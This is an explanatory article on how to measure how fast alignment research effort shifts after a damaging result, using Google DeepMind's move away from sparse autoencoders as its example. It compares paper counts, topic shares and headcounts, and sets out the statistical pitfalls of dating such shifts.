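# Measuring how fast alignment research effort moves after a damaging result

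## What does it mean for research effort to move, and how is its speed defined?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and how to check whether they do. It makes up much of technical AI safety. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes that broader field as technical work to keep future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world. Teams at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do a large part of alignment research, alongside nonprofits, university groups and independent researchers. Many of their papers appear first as preprints, posted online before peer review, and some appear again months later at machine learning conferences. A fair amount of work appears only as posts on two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

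*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a LessWrong post, puts technical AI safety at about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs, one FTE being one person's full working time) in 67 active organisations, with FTEs growing by about 21% a year. A team of a dozen people is therefore about 2% of the field. Occasionally a result makes a popular line of work look less promising, and people then disagree about how quickly researchers moved to other work, or whether they moved at all. No published study seems to have measured this speed directly for alignment research. Part of the difficulty is that "the field moved on quickly" can mean several things, and some can be true while others are false.

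### Damaging results, effort and attention

A damaging result is a finding that lowers the expected value of further work on a research line. It might be a failed replication, a loss to a simple baseline, or a proof that an approach cannot do what people wanted from it. The finding itself may be excellent work.

The best documented recent example concerns sparse autoencoders. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes with them. Researchers have mostly assumed that a single number in such a list mixes several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to represent each list as a combination of a few active features, out of many thousands, and to rebuild the list from those few. Researchers don't choose the features in advance, but they hope each one matches a single concept, so that a person can name it by looking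 at the texts that activate it. A linear probe is a simpler tool that detects one property chosen in advance. Researchers collect examples labelled for that property, such as prompts that do and don't ask for help with something harmful, and fit a weight to each number in the list so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. This takes little compute. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that linear probes, a simple baseline, had beaten SAEs at detecting harmful requests.

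Research effort is the researcher time, money and computing power that go into a line of work. People usually care about effort when they ask whether a field has moved, but outsiders can hardly see it. For the FTE figures above, the post's author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published outputs, then made a self-described intuitive guess. One commenter noticed that each revision had also raised the figures for past years, and thought the current total might be too low by 50 to 100%. The author attributed part of the revision to a change in the model. Estimates for a single topic are even coarser. Arb Research estimates that 50 to 100 FTEs worked in 2025 on "sparse coding", its heading for SAEs and related methods. That range is so wide that the estimate might not need to change even if half of those people left.

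So most attempts at measurement use research attention instead, meaning the visible traces of interest in a line of work, such as papers, citations and posts. Attention is only a proxy for effort. A preprint may take one person a month or ten people a year. A project that a team abandons may leave no paper at all, and a company may keep its results to itself. According to the survey's *Methodology* page, its compilers used only public information, did not cover private documents or chat servers, and ended up mostly with work that lends itself to being written up.

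A count of papers also has to be compared with the size of the field. A topic's share is its count divided by the count for the wider field in the same period, and share and count can move in opposite directions. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that AI safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Over the same years, interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, fell from 55.9% of those papers to 32.5%. Those shares work out to roughly 19 papers in 2020 and roughly 417 in 2025. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, although its count rose from about 6 papers to about 8. The 2020 shares are based on very few papers, so their exact values are unreliable, but the agent foundations figures show that a topic's share can collapse without anyone leaving it, because newcomers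 chose other topics. Share is therefore a better measure than count of where a growing field puts its effort, but it is a poor measure of what particular people did.

### From a private result to a citation

Several events occur, usually in roughly this order, between someone learning that a method has failed and the resulting change appearing in a citation database. An indicator is any countable or datable record that helps show when one of these events happened.

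| What happens | How an outsider can date it |
|---|---|
| Someone learns of the result privately | Not at the time; sometimes from a later recollection |
| The team decides to change course | The same |
| The team publishes the result | Date on the preprint or post |
| The team announces the change | Posts, talks, revised team descriptions |
| New work starts | Fellowship project lists, job postings, grants |
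| Preprints on the new subject appear | Monthly preprint counts |
| Conference papers appear | Published proceedings |
| Citations accumulate | Citation databases |

The top two rows matter most for effort but have the worst records, mostly people's later recollections. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, recalled in a talk released in March 2025 that about a year earlier he had thought SAEs might be a very big deal, and that he and much of the field had since grown less certain. According to Nanda (2025), in *White-box Methods for AI Control*, some of that doubt came before his team tested SAEs on a practical task, so the published result came late in a change of mind that had already begun.

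In real cases, the steps also happen together or out of order. Smith and colleagues published the negative result and announced the change of priorities in the same post. A much broader announcement came later, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes a pivot over the preceding year away from fully reverse-engineering models. Nanda (2025) mentioned in a talk on 1 December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the posts had gone up the day before. Using that more prominent announcement to date the team's move away from SAEs would give a date about eight months too late.

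Records further down the table are better but take longer to appear. Project lists for training fellowships come early, because a mentor has to choose a subject before anyone writes a paper on it. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the projects of four such programmes in December 2026 and reads each one as a bet on where the next researchers should go. Conference proceedings are among the last to appear. Silva's count, made in November 2026, stops at 2025 because several of the 2026 conferences had not yet published their proceedings.

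### Three quantities inside the word "fast"

Three numbers describe a fall in a topic's share after a damaging result. The onset lag is the time from the event date (the date from which one counts the response) to the first detectable departure from the expected course. The half-adjustment time is the time by which half of the eventual change has happened. The size of the change is the difference between the old and new levels. A field can start to react within weeks and then take years to finish, or wait a year and move all at once.

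A simple model keeps the three apart. Let *s*₀ be the topic's share before the change, *s*₁ the level at which it eventually settles, *t*₀ the date on which the share starts to move, and *k* the rate of adjustment. From *t*₀ onwards,

s(t) = s₀ + (s₁ − s₀)(1 − exp(−k(t − t₀))).

At *t*₀ the exponential equals 1 and the share is still *s*₀. As time passes, the exponential shrinks towards zero and the share approaches *s*₁. Half of the change has happened when exp(−k(t − t₀)) = ½, which gives t − t₀ = ln 2 / k, or about 0.69/k. This half-adjustment time is measured from *t*₀. The time from the event date also includes the wait before the share started to move.

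If a share falls from 20% towards 10% with k = 0.1 per month, the remaining gap shrinks by a little under a tenth each month. The share is about 19% after one month and reaches 15%, the halfway point, after ln 2 / 0.1 ≈ 6.9 months. After a year it is about 13%, and 90% of the change takes 23 months.

The onset lag measured in such data is longer than the true delay because a small early movement can't be distinguished from noise. If the monthly share normally varies by two percentage points, the fall in this example stays within the usual range for a little over two months. A smaller topic with noisier counts would seem to react later even if its researchers behaved the same way.

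A worse problem with early data is that the curve's initial slope is k(s₁ − s₀), so different combinations of speed and size can produce the same start. A ten-point fall with k = 0.1 and a two-point fall with k = 0.5 both begin at one point a month. The first has a half-adjustment time of seven months and halves the topic's size, while the second has a half-adjustment time of six weeks and shrinks it only slightly. Nobody could tell them apart in a noisy series for the first month or two, which is a good reason to distrust confident statements about speed made soon after a result comes out.

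The exponential form has some precedent in studies of science at large. *Attention decay in science* (2015) fits exponential decay rates to the citations papers receive after their peak year, and finds faster decay in physics and chemistry than in biology and medicine. *Trends in condensed matter physics* (2012) models whole topics and finds that many, especially those with limited applications, grow fast and then decay exponentially as a fraction of publications. Topics that proved useful to industry or to basic research, such as lasers, grew at least as fast as physics as a whole.

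Those precedents make the curve a reasonable first choice, but they describe the ordinary fading of topics and papers, with no damaging result required. A share that follows the curve closely is therefore no evidence about why it fell. Explaining the fall requires the counterfactual, the course the series would have taken without the result. Using the model above means assuming that this course was flat at *s*₀, which is often false. Google DeepMind's team gave disappointing progress as one reason for its pivot, and the arrival of far more capable models, with new behaviour to study, as another. The new models could have drawn people away from older topics even without the disappointing progress.

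### Choosing the event date

Here is an invented timeline. A team learns in January that its method fails. It stops working on the method in March and publishes the failure in June. Papers that it had already submitted keep coming out until May of the next year, so the following June is the first month in which its output on the topic drops. The lag then depends on where one starts counting and what one counts:

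| Event date | Lag until working time falls (March) | Lag until papers fall (June of the next year) |
|---|---|---|
| January: the team learns of the failure | 2 months | 17 months |
| March: the team decides | 0 months | 15 months |
| June: the team publishes | −3 months | 12 months |

All six numbers are correct, so a supporter can say the team responded three months before its own result was public, and a critic can say it was still publishing papers on a failed method almost a year afterwards. A lag means little unless its author gives both the event date and the indicator.

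Which date to use depends on whose response we are measuring. The private date makes sense for the team that found the problem, and their lag from publication can be negative because they can start responding before they publish. For everyone else, the publication date is better, since most of them could not have reacted to the details earlier, though results do leak and other groups may be running into the same problem.

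Often there is no single damaging result whose date can serve as the starting point. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own findings were disheartening but would not alone have made them pivot. Other groups had meanwhile got poor results from SAEs on other tasks, including steering a model's behaviour and making it forget things, and the results together mattered more than any one of them. An analyst could then count from the first negative result, from the most widely read one, or from the point at which several had accumulated. It is best to choose before looking at the series, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the date that gives the tidiest drop.

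### Leaving, reforming, renaming and criticising

Researchers can also respond strongly to a damaging result without leaving the topic. The Google DeepMind team stopped making SAEs the main object of its research, but its own statements leave it unclear whether it gave up on them. When an interviewer asked whether it had, Nanda answered "Basically", to laughter, then called SAEs one of several useful tools. The team's written post says "we are not committing to giving up on SAEs".

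The same post asks other researchers to work less on improving the standard trade-off between how few features an SAE uses and how well it rebuilds the activations, and more on why SAEs fall short on practical tasks and how to fix that. If every SAE researcher had fully followed this advice, the effort would have changed direction completely, but the number of SAE papers could have stayed the same. To notice the change, someone would have to read the abstracts or sort the papers by research question.

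Labels can exaggerate or hide the movement of research effort. Old work can continue under a new label, which looks like an exit, and a team can keep its label while doing something else. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote that they did not particularly care whether people called them the Mechanistic Interpretability Team. According to *Methodology*, the yearly survey's compilers changed its top-level division in 2025 from "control" versus "understanding" to "black-box" versus "white-box", split and merged research agendas, and expect to adapt the scheme again. A topic's size may differ between successive editions because of these changes alone.

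A count of papers on a topic also includes papers that criticise it. The title of AxBench, a benchmark paper, states that simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering language models, and the title of a reply states that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. A keyword search for "sparse autoencoders" finds both papers, although only one favours the method. Arb Research's list of 44 outputs on sparse coding in 2025 likewise includes *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, the second of which also appears in the survey's list of critiques of the approach. In the months after a damaging result, attention to a topic can therefore rise while the effort to build on it falls.

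## What do existing counts of AI safety research show?

Researchers and volunteers have counted AI safety work about ten times since 2020. Most of those who measured growth found a lot of it, but the totals range from 383 papers to more than 50,000, mostly because the projects defined safety differently and searched different places. None of the projects set out to measure how researchers respond to a damaging result, so their usefulness here depends on whether their data can be reused for that purpose.

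### Counts from scholarly databases

The largest totals come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that trained a machine learning model to pick out safety-related articles from hundreds of millions of publications. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. Output roughly quadrupled over that period, growing by 315%, but safety made up only about 2% of AI research. An update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 and reported growth of 312%. The share was still about 2% because AI research as a whole was growing too.

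These figures cover far more than alignment. ETO calls its definition very broad and warns that the model sometimes includes articles that don't belong. Prominent topics in the first report included gender bias, algorithmic fairness and data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data so that it learns the wrong thing).

The editions also can't be combined into a single series, because they would show a drop in American safety research that probably never happened. In the update, about 13,500 articles (30%) had authors from American organisations. ETO's newer data, for 2019 to 2024, include only 11,829. The newer period drops 2018 and adds 2024, and American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so the total should have risen unless 2018 was an exceptionally productive year. More likely, the corpus, the classifier or the affiliation records changed between editions.

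Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, started from citations instead. They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown centre that runs ETO. CSET groups papers into clusters according to which papers cite one another. Toner and Acharya looked for clusters on three subjects:

- robustness, which concerns systems that work well in general but fail in certain circumstances
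- interpretability
- reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be instead of receiving a fixed one

The study started with 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers matched its keywords and at least half were about AI. It kept eight after a review of paper titles and abstracts. These eight contained 15,197 papers, with 6,154 in the robustness clusters, 5,004 in interpretability and 4,039 in reward learning. That was under 1% of the 1.9 million papers in all AI clusters. The eight clusters include some irrelevant work, especially in reward learning, where about 68% of papers in the largest cluster were judged relevant.

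Clusters are useful for tracking a line of research because they don't depend on particular words, so a line that changes its name might stay in the same cluster. But CSET has to redraw the clusters as new papers arrive. It made a major update between the time Toner and Acharya chose their eight clusters and the time they published, and none of the eight survived in its old form. Toner and Acharya could only point readers to the closest match for each in the new map.

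Their yearly charts come closer than any other count to showing a field react to a result. Two papers, published in 2014 and 2015, introduced adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail, such as a photo of a school bus that a classifier labels an ostrich. The robustness clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014. They start growing slowly around 2015 and rapidly around 2017, about three years after the first paper. But this was an exciting result that opened up a subject, and researchers may abandon a subject faster or slower than they join one. The method also favours this pattern, since clusters form around citations and heavily cited early papers will tend to look like the start of a new line of research.

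Toner and Acharya suggest that a second dated event, the European Union's enactment of a privacy law in 2016, may have accelerated European work on interpretability, because the law might oblige companies to explain automated decisions. Interpretability research was also growing quickly outside Europe, so testing this suggestion would require estimating how much the European work would have grown without the law.

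An older count has similar strengths and weaknesses. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019 in eleven subfields, and adjusted their queries until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. They already found that interpretability and explainable AI contributed more to the field's growth than any other subject. Their definition included a lot of ordinary machine learning, with decision trees, fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms among the common keywords. They also noted that much interesting work appeared only as preprints or blog posts, and that some organisations had decided not to publish most of theirs.

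Reading papers by hand gives a far smaller total. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, retrieved 2,666 papers from Scopus and Web of Science and another 117 by following references from 11 influential papers. They kept 383, each of which had to state a clear need for safe AI as part of its motivation and offer something beyond one narrow application. Kasirzadeh explained in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that they wanted to see how well the published work matched the common association of AI safety with human extinction. They found a poor match, and the most frequent of their eight types of risk was noise and outliers, meaning models that perform badly on messy or unusual data. The review includes yearly counts for each risk type, but they ran their search on 1 November 2023, before the negative results on sparse autoencoders of 2024 and 2025.

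### The 2026 conference tracker

The most detailed counts come from a 2026 LessWrong post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, and its accompanying website. The post covers every paper that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine learning conferences, had accepted since 2019. A language model assigned each of the 55,794 papers to one of four classes based on its title and abstract: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

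| Conference year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Nine in ten of the safety papers date from 2024 or later. The sparse autoencoder results are hard to study because they arrived during the steepest growth on record. There is hardly any earlier history to estimate a normal trend from, and assuming a flat one would be clearly wrong. A topic could lose half its researchers in such a period, and there could still be more papers on it than the year before.

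The model also sorted the safety papers into 17 subdomains:

| Subdomain | Papers | Subdomain | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Alignment training | 457 | Agent foundations | 27 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Policy and governance | 26 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Control | 9 |
| Safeguards | 199 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Model organisms | 5 |
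| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Biorisk | 3 |
| Monitoring | 53 | AI welfare | 2 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | | |

Adversarial robustness, which includes defending models against the altered inputs described above, was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability overtook it in 2023. The paper doesn't test an explanation for this change, and the totals can't show whether robustness researchers left or newcomers chose interpretability.

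Some of the small numbers reflect what conferences publish more than how much work the field does. Control research, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if those systems are trying to cause harm, has only nine papers in this count. The authors acknowledge that they left out workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety work appears. (Arb Research's yearly survey does include forum posts.) They recommend reading their results as a record of how safety is entering mainstream AI research, which seems right.

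The post also counts papers with links to safety organisations, training programmes or funders. A program searched each paper's first page and acknowledgments for names from a list of these groups, and a language model verified the matches. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text did, or 16%. The post says the share is "slightly shrinking", but its totals suggest a more abrupt drop. Across all years, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a link, so excluding 2026, the share was about 450 of 1,350, or a third.

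Part of the drop may be an artefact. The tracker misses an estimated 10% of affiliations, and if its list leaves out newer organisations, the undercount will be largest in recent years. Even so, most of the growth evidently comes from people outside the dedicated safety organisations. They may be slower to hear about a damaging result that circulates on forums and in private conversations, or they may care less about it if their aim is to publish. A series that mixes the two groups will mostly reflect the larger one. The tracker's data could be used to separate the groups and compare their responses, although nobody seems to have done so.

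When each paper is credited to the organisation that led it, the top three are MATS, a training fellowship, with 48 papers, the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When papers are counted by any affiliation, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. So a company's staff often work on papers that someone else leads. If a company team drops a topic, the outside projects its members advise might carry on for a while, or might lose their mentors and stop.

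### Why the totals disagree

Two studies of overlapping conferences give the clearest evidence on definitions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined how much the safety and ethics communities work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 remaining papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. In the co-author network built from these papers, 83.1% of links connected researchers in the same community.

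Silva later matched many of these papers to her own dataset of ten conferences and compared the labels. The definitions differ as follows:

| | Roytburg and Miller | Silva |
|---|---|---|
| Main idea of safety | Making machine learning systems safe, broadly understood | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems |
| A more robust image classifier | Safety | Reliability |
| Explaining a model's decision to the person it affects | Safety, once explainability is merged in | Ethics |
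| General insight into how models represent things | Safety, on the same basis | Safety |
| How papers enter the count | Keywords, then a language model | A language model reads every title and abstract |

The two studies agreed about ethics on 81% of papers. But of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva's classifier put only 27.3% in that class, with 31.0% in reliability, 32.1% in general machine learning and 9.6% in ethics. Some of the general papers used safety words in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning. So two careful studies of the same papers can differ by a factor of more than three in how many they count as safety. Neither is wrong, but the effect of a damaging result about robustness might barely show up in one of them.

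Definitions can also change the apparent direction of a trend, which matters more here than the totals. The tracker and Silva use similar four-way schemes and related language models, and their safety shares for 2025 are nearly the same (6.1% and 6.4%). Yet in the tracker, interpretability starts behind adversarial robustness and overtakes it, while in Silva's data it starts with more than half of all safety papers and falls to a third. The likely reason is that Silva counts work on the robustness of narrow image models as reliability, which removes those papers from the early safety counts and makes interpretability look dominant in 2020. Readers could easily mistake the later decline in its share for disappointment with interpretability, when some of the decline depends on how papers about image models are classified.

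Other projects decide what counts as safety research by its motive. A commenter on *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an earlier collection concerned with transformative AI, called the papers of the robustness researcher Dan Hendrycks "very borderline" and thought they would have existed even if no research were motivated by the safety of transformative AI. ETO's classifier does not require that motive. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes how the term "safety" has expanded to cover further kinds of harm, including harm to mental wellbeing. If researchers start calling their existing work safety research, keyword-based counts will rise even though the work hasn't changed.

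Counts also depend on where a project looks for papers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 generative AI papers from five AI companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025, and classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. They included work on deployed products, and found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing while their attention to bias declined. Their main source, the open database OpenAlex, contained no papers from Anthropic, which has one of the largest interpretability groups, so they collected Anthropic's papers from its website.

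*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, by a former quantitative trader, describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers built from about 350 starting papers. The author gathered some 8,000 papers that cited at least three of the starting papers, and the language model Claude read the roughly 3,000 it was confident were about safety. He says this method favours the starting papers and misses work outside the citation system. It could also miss movement between subjects, because researchers who switch to a new subject may stop citing the starting papers and so drop out of the database.

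### Counting people instead of papers

Headcounts come closer to measuring research effort, but the existing ones can't track its movement between topics. The 2025 LessWrong headcount gives about 600 technical FTEs, and its predecessor, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, gave about 300 for 2022. For the 2025 count, the author searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then guessed the size of each. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group listed with 10 FTEs, replied that about 18 would be more accurate. The researcher also noted that the count largely missed Chinese groups and people who work on safety at organisations that don't describe themselves as doing safety work.

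The historical figures are weaker still. The newer dataset applies each organisation's present size to every year since it was founded, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety FTEs in 2010, the year it began. No team grows or shrinks in the data, and the total changes only when an organisation opens or closes. The 2022 version instead assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily.

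The dataset also assigns each organisation a single category, so all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability and all 30 of Google DeepMind's count as miscellaneous technical research. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from sparse autoencoders in 2025, but that shift would not change any number in the dataset.

Still, the headcounts are a useful comparison for the paper counts. Between 2022 and 2025, the estimated number of technical FTEs doubled, while safety papers at the tracker's three conferences rose more than fifteenfold, from 48 to 744. Dedicated safety researchers may have become more productive or sent more of their work to conferences, but people left out of the headcount probably account for most of the difference. The 2022 paper count is also low partly because so much work was appearing elsewhere. A commenter on the 2022 headcount cited a study that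 had found over 400 alignment preprints and forum posts that year, so conference papers would be a poor guide to what the few hundred people in that headcount were doing.

### Could these data detect a response?

All of this is good evidence that AI safety research has grown, and reasonable evidence about which subjects it consists of under a stated definition. Measuring a response requires more. The data should come at least monthly, since a delay of a few months would disappear in yearly totals. They should separate individual research agendas, such as sparse autoencoders, from the broad areas they belong to. There also has to be a dated damaging result and an estimate of the counterfactual. None of the studies supplies either of those last two, and they fall short on the first two as well:

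| Count | Smallest time step | Topics it can follow |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | Year | Safety as a whole |
| Toner and Acharya | Year | Three areas |
| Juric and colleagues | Year | Eleven subfields |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Year | Eight types of risk |
| Roytburg and Miller | Year | Safety and ethics |
| Silva | Year | 19 subdomains |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Three conferences a year | 17 subdomains |
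| 2025 headcount | Year | One category per organisation |

Counts of papers on a broad topic can hide a sharp drop in research on a narrower one. Silva's shares imply about 417 interpretability papers in 2025. Suppose that one in ten concerned sparse autoencoders and that the number of those papers halved the next year, with everything else unchanged. The interpretability total would fall by only about 21 papers. If papers arrive independently, a count of 417 varies by about 20 (its square root) through chance alone, so nobody could detect the drop from the total.

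Classification errors add somewhat to this. Silva had a second language model repeat the judgement of whether safety was central enough for a paper to count, and the two models agreed on 85% of papers. An error that stays the same from year to year shifts the whole series up or down but leaves the trend mostly intact. The trend can be distorted if the error changes, for instance because researchers adopt new vocabulary after a damaging result.

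With co-authorship data like Roytburg and Miller's, split by year and topic, researchers could see particular people leaving a subject, which total counts cannot show. But Roytburg and Miller's network combines the years 2020 to 2025. It also excludes everyone with a single paper, which removes 78% of authors and presumably most newcomers.

Better data exist. The conference tracker's website has an experimental trend line for preprints, and its data are public, so an analyst could search the 657 interpretability abstracts for individual methods. *The Guardrail*, a website that uses a language model to tag new safety preprints every day, could supply dates precise enough for a monthly series. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) examines abrupt changes of topic across AI research as a whole. For alignment, an analyst would still have to choose a damaging result,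 decide on the event date, and estimate what would have happened without it.

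## How can a shift be dated from paper counts?

To date a shift, an analyst has to build a new monthly series of paper counts for the affected topic and test it for a break. The test takes a few lines of code. Building the series is harder, and several common mistakes can produce a convincing drop even when no researchers have left the topic.

### Choosing the papers

Conference proceedings are public lists of papers that reviewers have already filtered, but every paper at a conference gets the same date, and databases don't cover all conferences and years equally well. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 104,482 papers from 22 conferences. Its core machine learning group, which includes NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, has 264 papers for 2020 and 4,703 for 2021. Those three conferences alone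 accepted 3,669 papers in 2020, so most of the apparent surge is due to missing data. The group then shrinks by 24% between 2024 and 2025, while Silva's figures for the same three conferences rise by 38%. Someone looking for a response to a result from early 2025 could easily mistake that drop for one.

Dating a shift also depends on the length of the intervals used to group papers. For *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 106,622 conference papers from 2000 to 2024 and grouped them into five-year intervals. Those intervals suit their long-term comparison but would hide any shift in research effort after a damaging result.

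Preprints are better for dating because each one has its own submission date. The analyst should use the date of the first version, because authors often post revisions, and a March paper revised in November would otherwise look like new work in November.

Even counts based on first-version dates depend on the calendar. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, collected about 1.46 million arXiv preprints and found ten times fewer submissions at weekends. A month can have 20 to 23 weekdays, so the monthly count for a steady topic could vary by about 14% for this reason alone.

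### Deciding which papers belong

The simplest way to define a topic is with a list of keywords. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) tried this in *Unboxing the Black Box* for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. Most of their results from PubMed, a medical database, were about mechanisms in medicine. In Web of Science, the phrase returned only 24 papers in April 2025. Those were relevant, but the search missed researchers who do this work without using the name, and everything published on blogs and forums.

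Names also come to cover more methods, so the error can change over time. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that probing existed long before mechanistic interpretability and that researchers now often classify it as a mechanistic method. If people left sparse autoencoders for probes and described the new work as mechanistic, a search for "mechanistic interpretability" would show no change.

Grouping papers by content avoids some of this. Citation clusters are one option, but the Georgetown clusters described earlier changed too much between updates to give a continuous series. Xue and colleagues instead converted each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, grouped papers whose numbers were close together, and had a language model name the groups. This produced more than 300 topics averaging fewer than 350 papers each over six years, and alignment research agendas are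 often smaller than that. Rerunning the clustering with new papers can also move the boundaries between topics, so the grouping of papers from before the event may depend on papers written after it.

For a narrow topic, the best choice is probably a language model that checks abstracts against a written definition. Silva did this in two stages. A cheap first pass kept any paper that might be relevant. Silva then used a longer prompt, with worked examples of borderline cases, on the papers that remained. This cost about 81% less than using the long prompt on every paper. For a study of a damaging result, the prompt should also have the model record whether each paper extends the method, applies it, tests it or argues against it. The model and the prompt have to stay the same for the whole series.

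Someone then has to check the labels by hand. Agreement between two models can be misleading when most papers get the same label. Silva's two models agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to count, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was only 0.46. One of the researchers read the cases where the models disagreed. She sided with the main model in 29 of 34 cases on this question but in only 12 of 30 from the first pass, where all 18 errors were papers it should have dropped. The first pass was meant to err toward keeping papers. Reading only the disagreements can't reveal papers that both models got wrong, so checking a random sample is safer.

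The sample should include papers from before and after the event, and the reader shouldn't know which are which. If the classifier finds 90% of the topic's papers before the event but only 77% afterwards because authors have changed their vocabulary, the measured count falls by 14% even though output hasn't changed. Reliably distinguishing those two rates takes roughly 130 papers from each period that are known to belong to the topic. For a topic with 20 papers a month, that is more than six months of papers from each period.

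### Counts, shares and denominators

Raw paper counts are hard to interpret when the whole field is growing quickly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, published in June 2026, covers 80,814 papers from five conferences between 2017 and 2025. The yearly total rose from 8,733 in 2022 to 19,800 in 2025, so a topic that kept the same share would have 2.3 times as many papers. A flat count can therefore mean a steep decline in share. At ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, neural machine translation peaked at 64 papers in 2019 and has been roughly flat since 2022. ACL grew from 1,651 to 4,547 papers in this dataset between 2022 and 2025, so translation lost nearly two-thirds of its share there.

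Dividing a topic's paper count by the field's total corrects for the field's growth but brings in any errors in that total. For example, *Topical Phase Transitions* and Silva both describe their data as main-track papers only, but between 2020 and 2021 the number of ACL papers rises from 1,263 to 1,849 in the first and falls from 778 to 708 in the second. A topic with the same number of ACL papers in both years would lose 32% of its share in the first dataset and gain 10% in the second. Presumably one of them includes papers from other tracks.

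Real jumps in the total number of safety papers also make a topic's share misleading. Silva counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024, so a topic with the same number of papers in both years would have lost 72% of its share of safety research.

Dividing a topic's paper count by a larger total, such as all machine learning preprints, makes its share less sensitive to a sudden boom in safety papers. It also removes most of the weekday effect, because papers on other topics follow the same weekly pattern. The analyst should choose the denominator before looking at the results and publish the raw counts next to the shares. If both fall, people are more likely to have left the topic. If only the share falls, the analyst should check the denominator first.

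### From a halted project to a missing paper

Papers record decisions that people made months earlier. Imagine a topic in which researchers start 20 projects a month, each of which leads to one paper after somewhere between 3 and 12 months, with all durations in that range equally likely. One night everyone stops starting projects but finishes those already under way. The number of papers in a month, *t* months later, is 20 times the fraction of projects that take longer than *t*:

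- for the first 3 months: 20
- from month 3 to month 12: 20 × (12 − t)/9
- after month 12: 0

Output therefore stays at 20 for three months and then falls steadily over the next nine. It is about 13 at six months and reaches 10, the halfway point, at seven and a half. The half-adjustment time is thus seven and a half months for papers, even though it is zero for new projects. An analyst who didn't know how long projects took could mistake this instant response for a slow one.

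Paper counts could fall earlier if researchers abandon half-finished projects, or rise temporarily if they rush to publish before interest disappears. A temporary rise might look like evidence that the damaging result had no effect.

Conference deadlines then turn the smooth curve into steps. Recent submission deadlines for ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR have fallen around late January, mid-May and late September, and many authors post their preprints at about the same time. Suppose half of the topic's 240 papers a year are spread evenly over all twelve months and the other half are split equally among the three deadline months. Nine months then have 10 papers each and three have 50. If a damaging result appears just after a deadline, the next month's count falls by 80% even if the result has no effect.

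Deadlines also make the delay look longer or shorter than it is. If new projects stop at the start of February, most papers for the May deadline are already far enough along to finish, so the May peak is nearly normal, but the September peak is about half its usual height. Dating the change from the peaks would put it in September rather than February.

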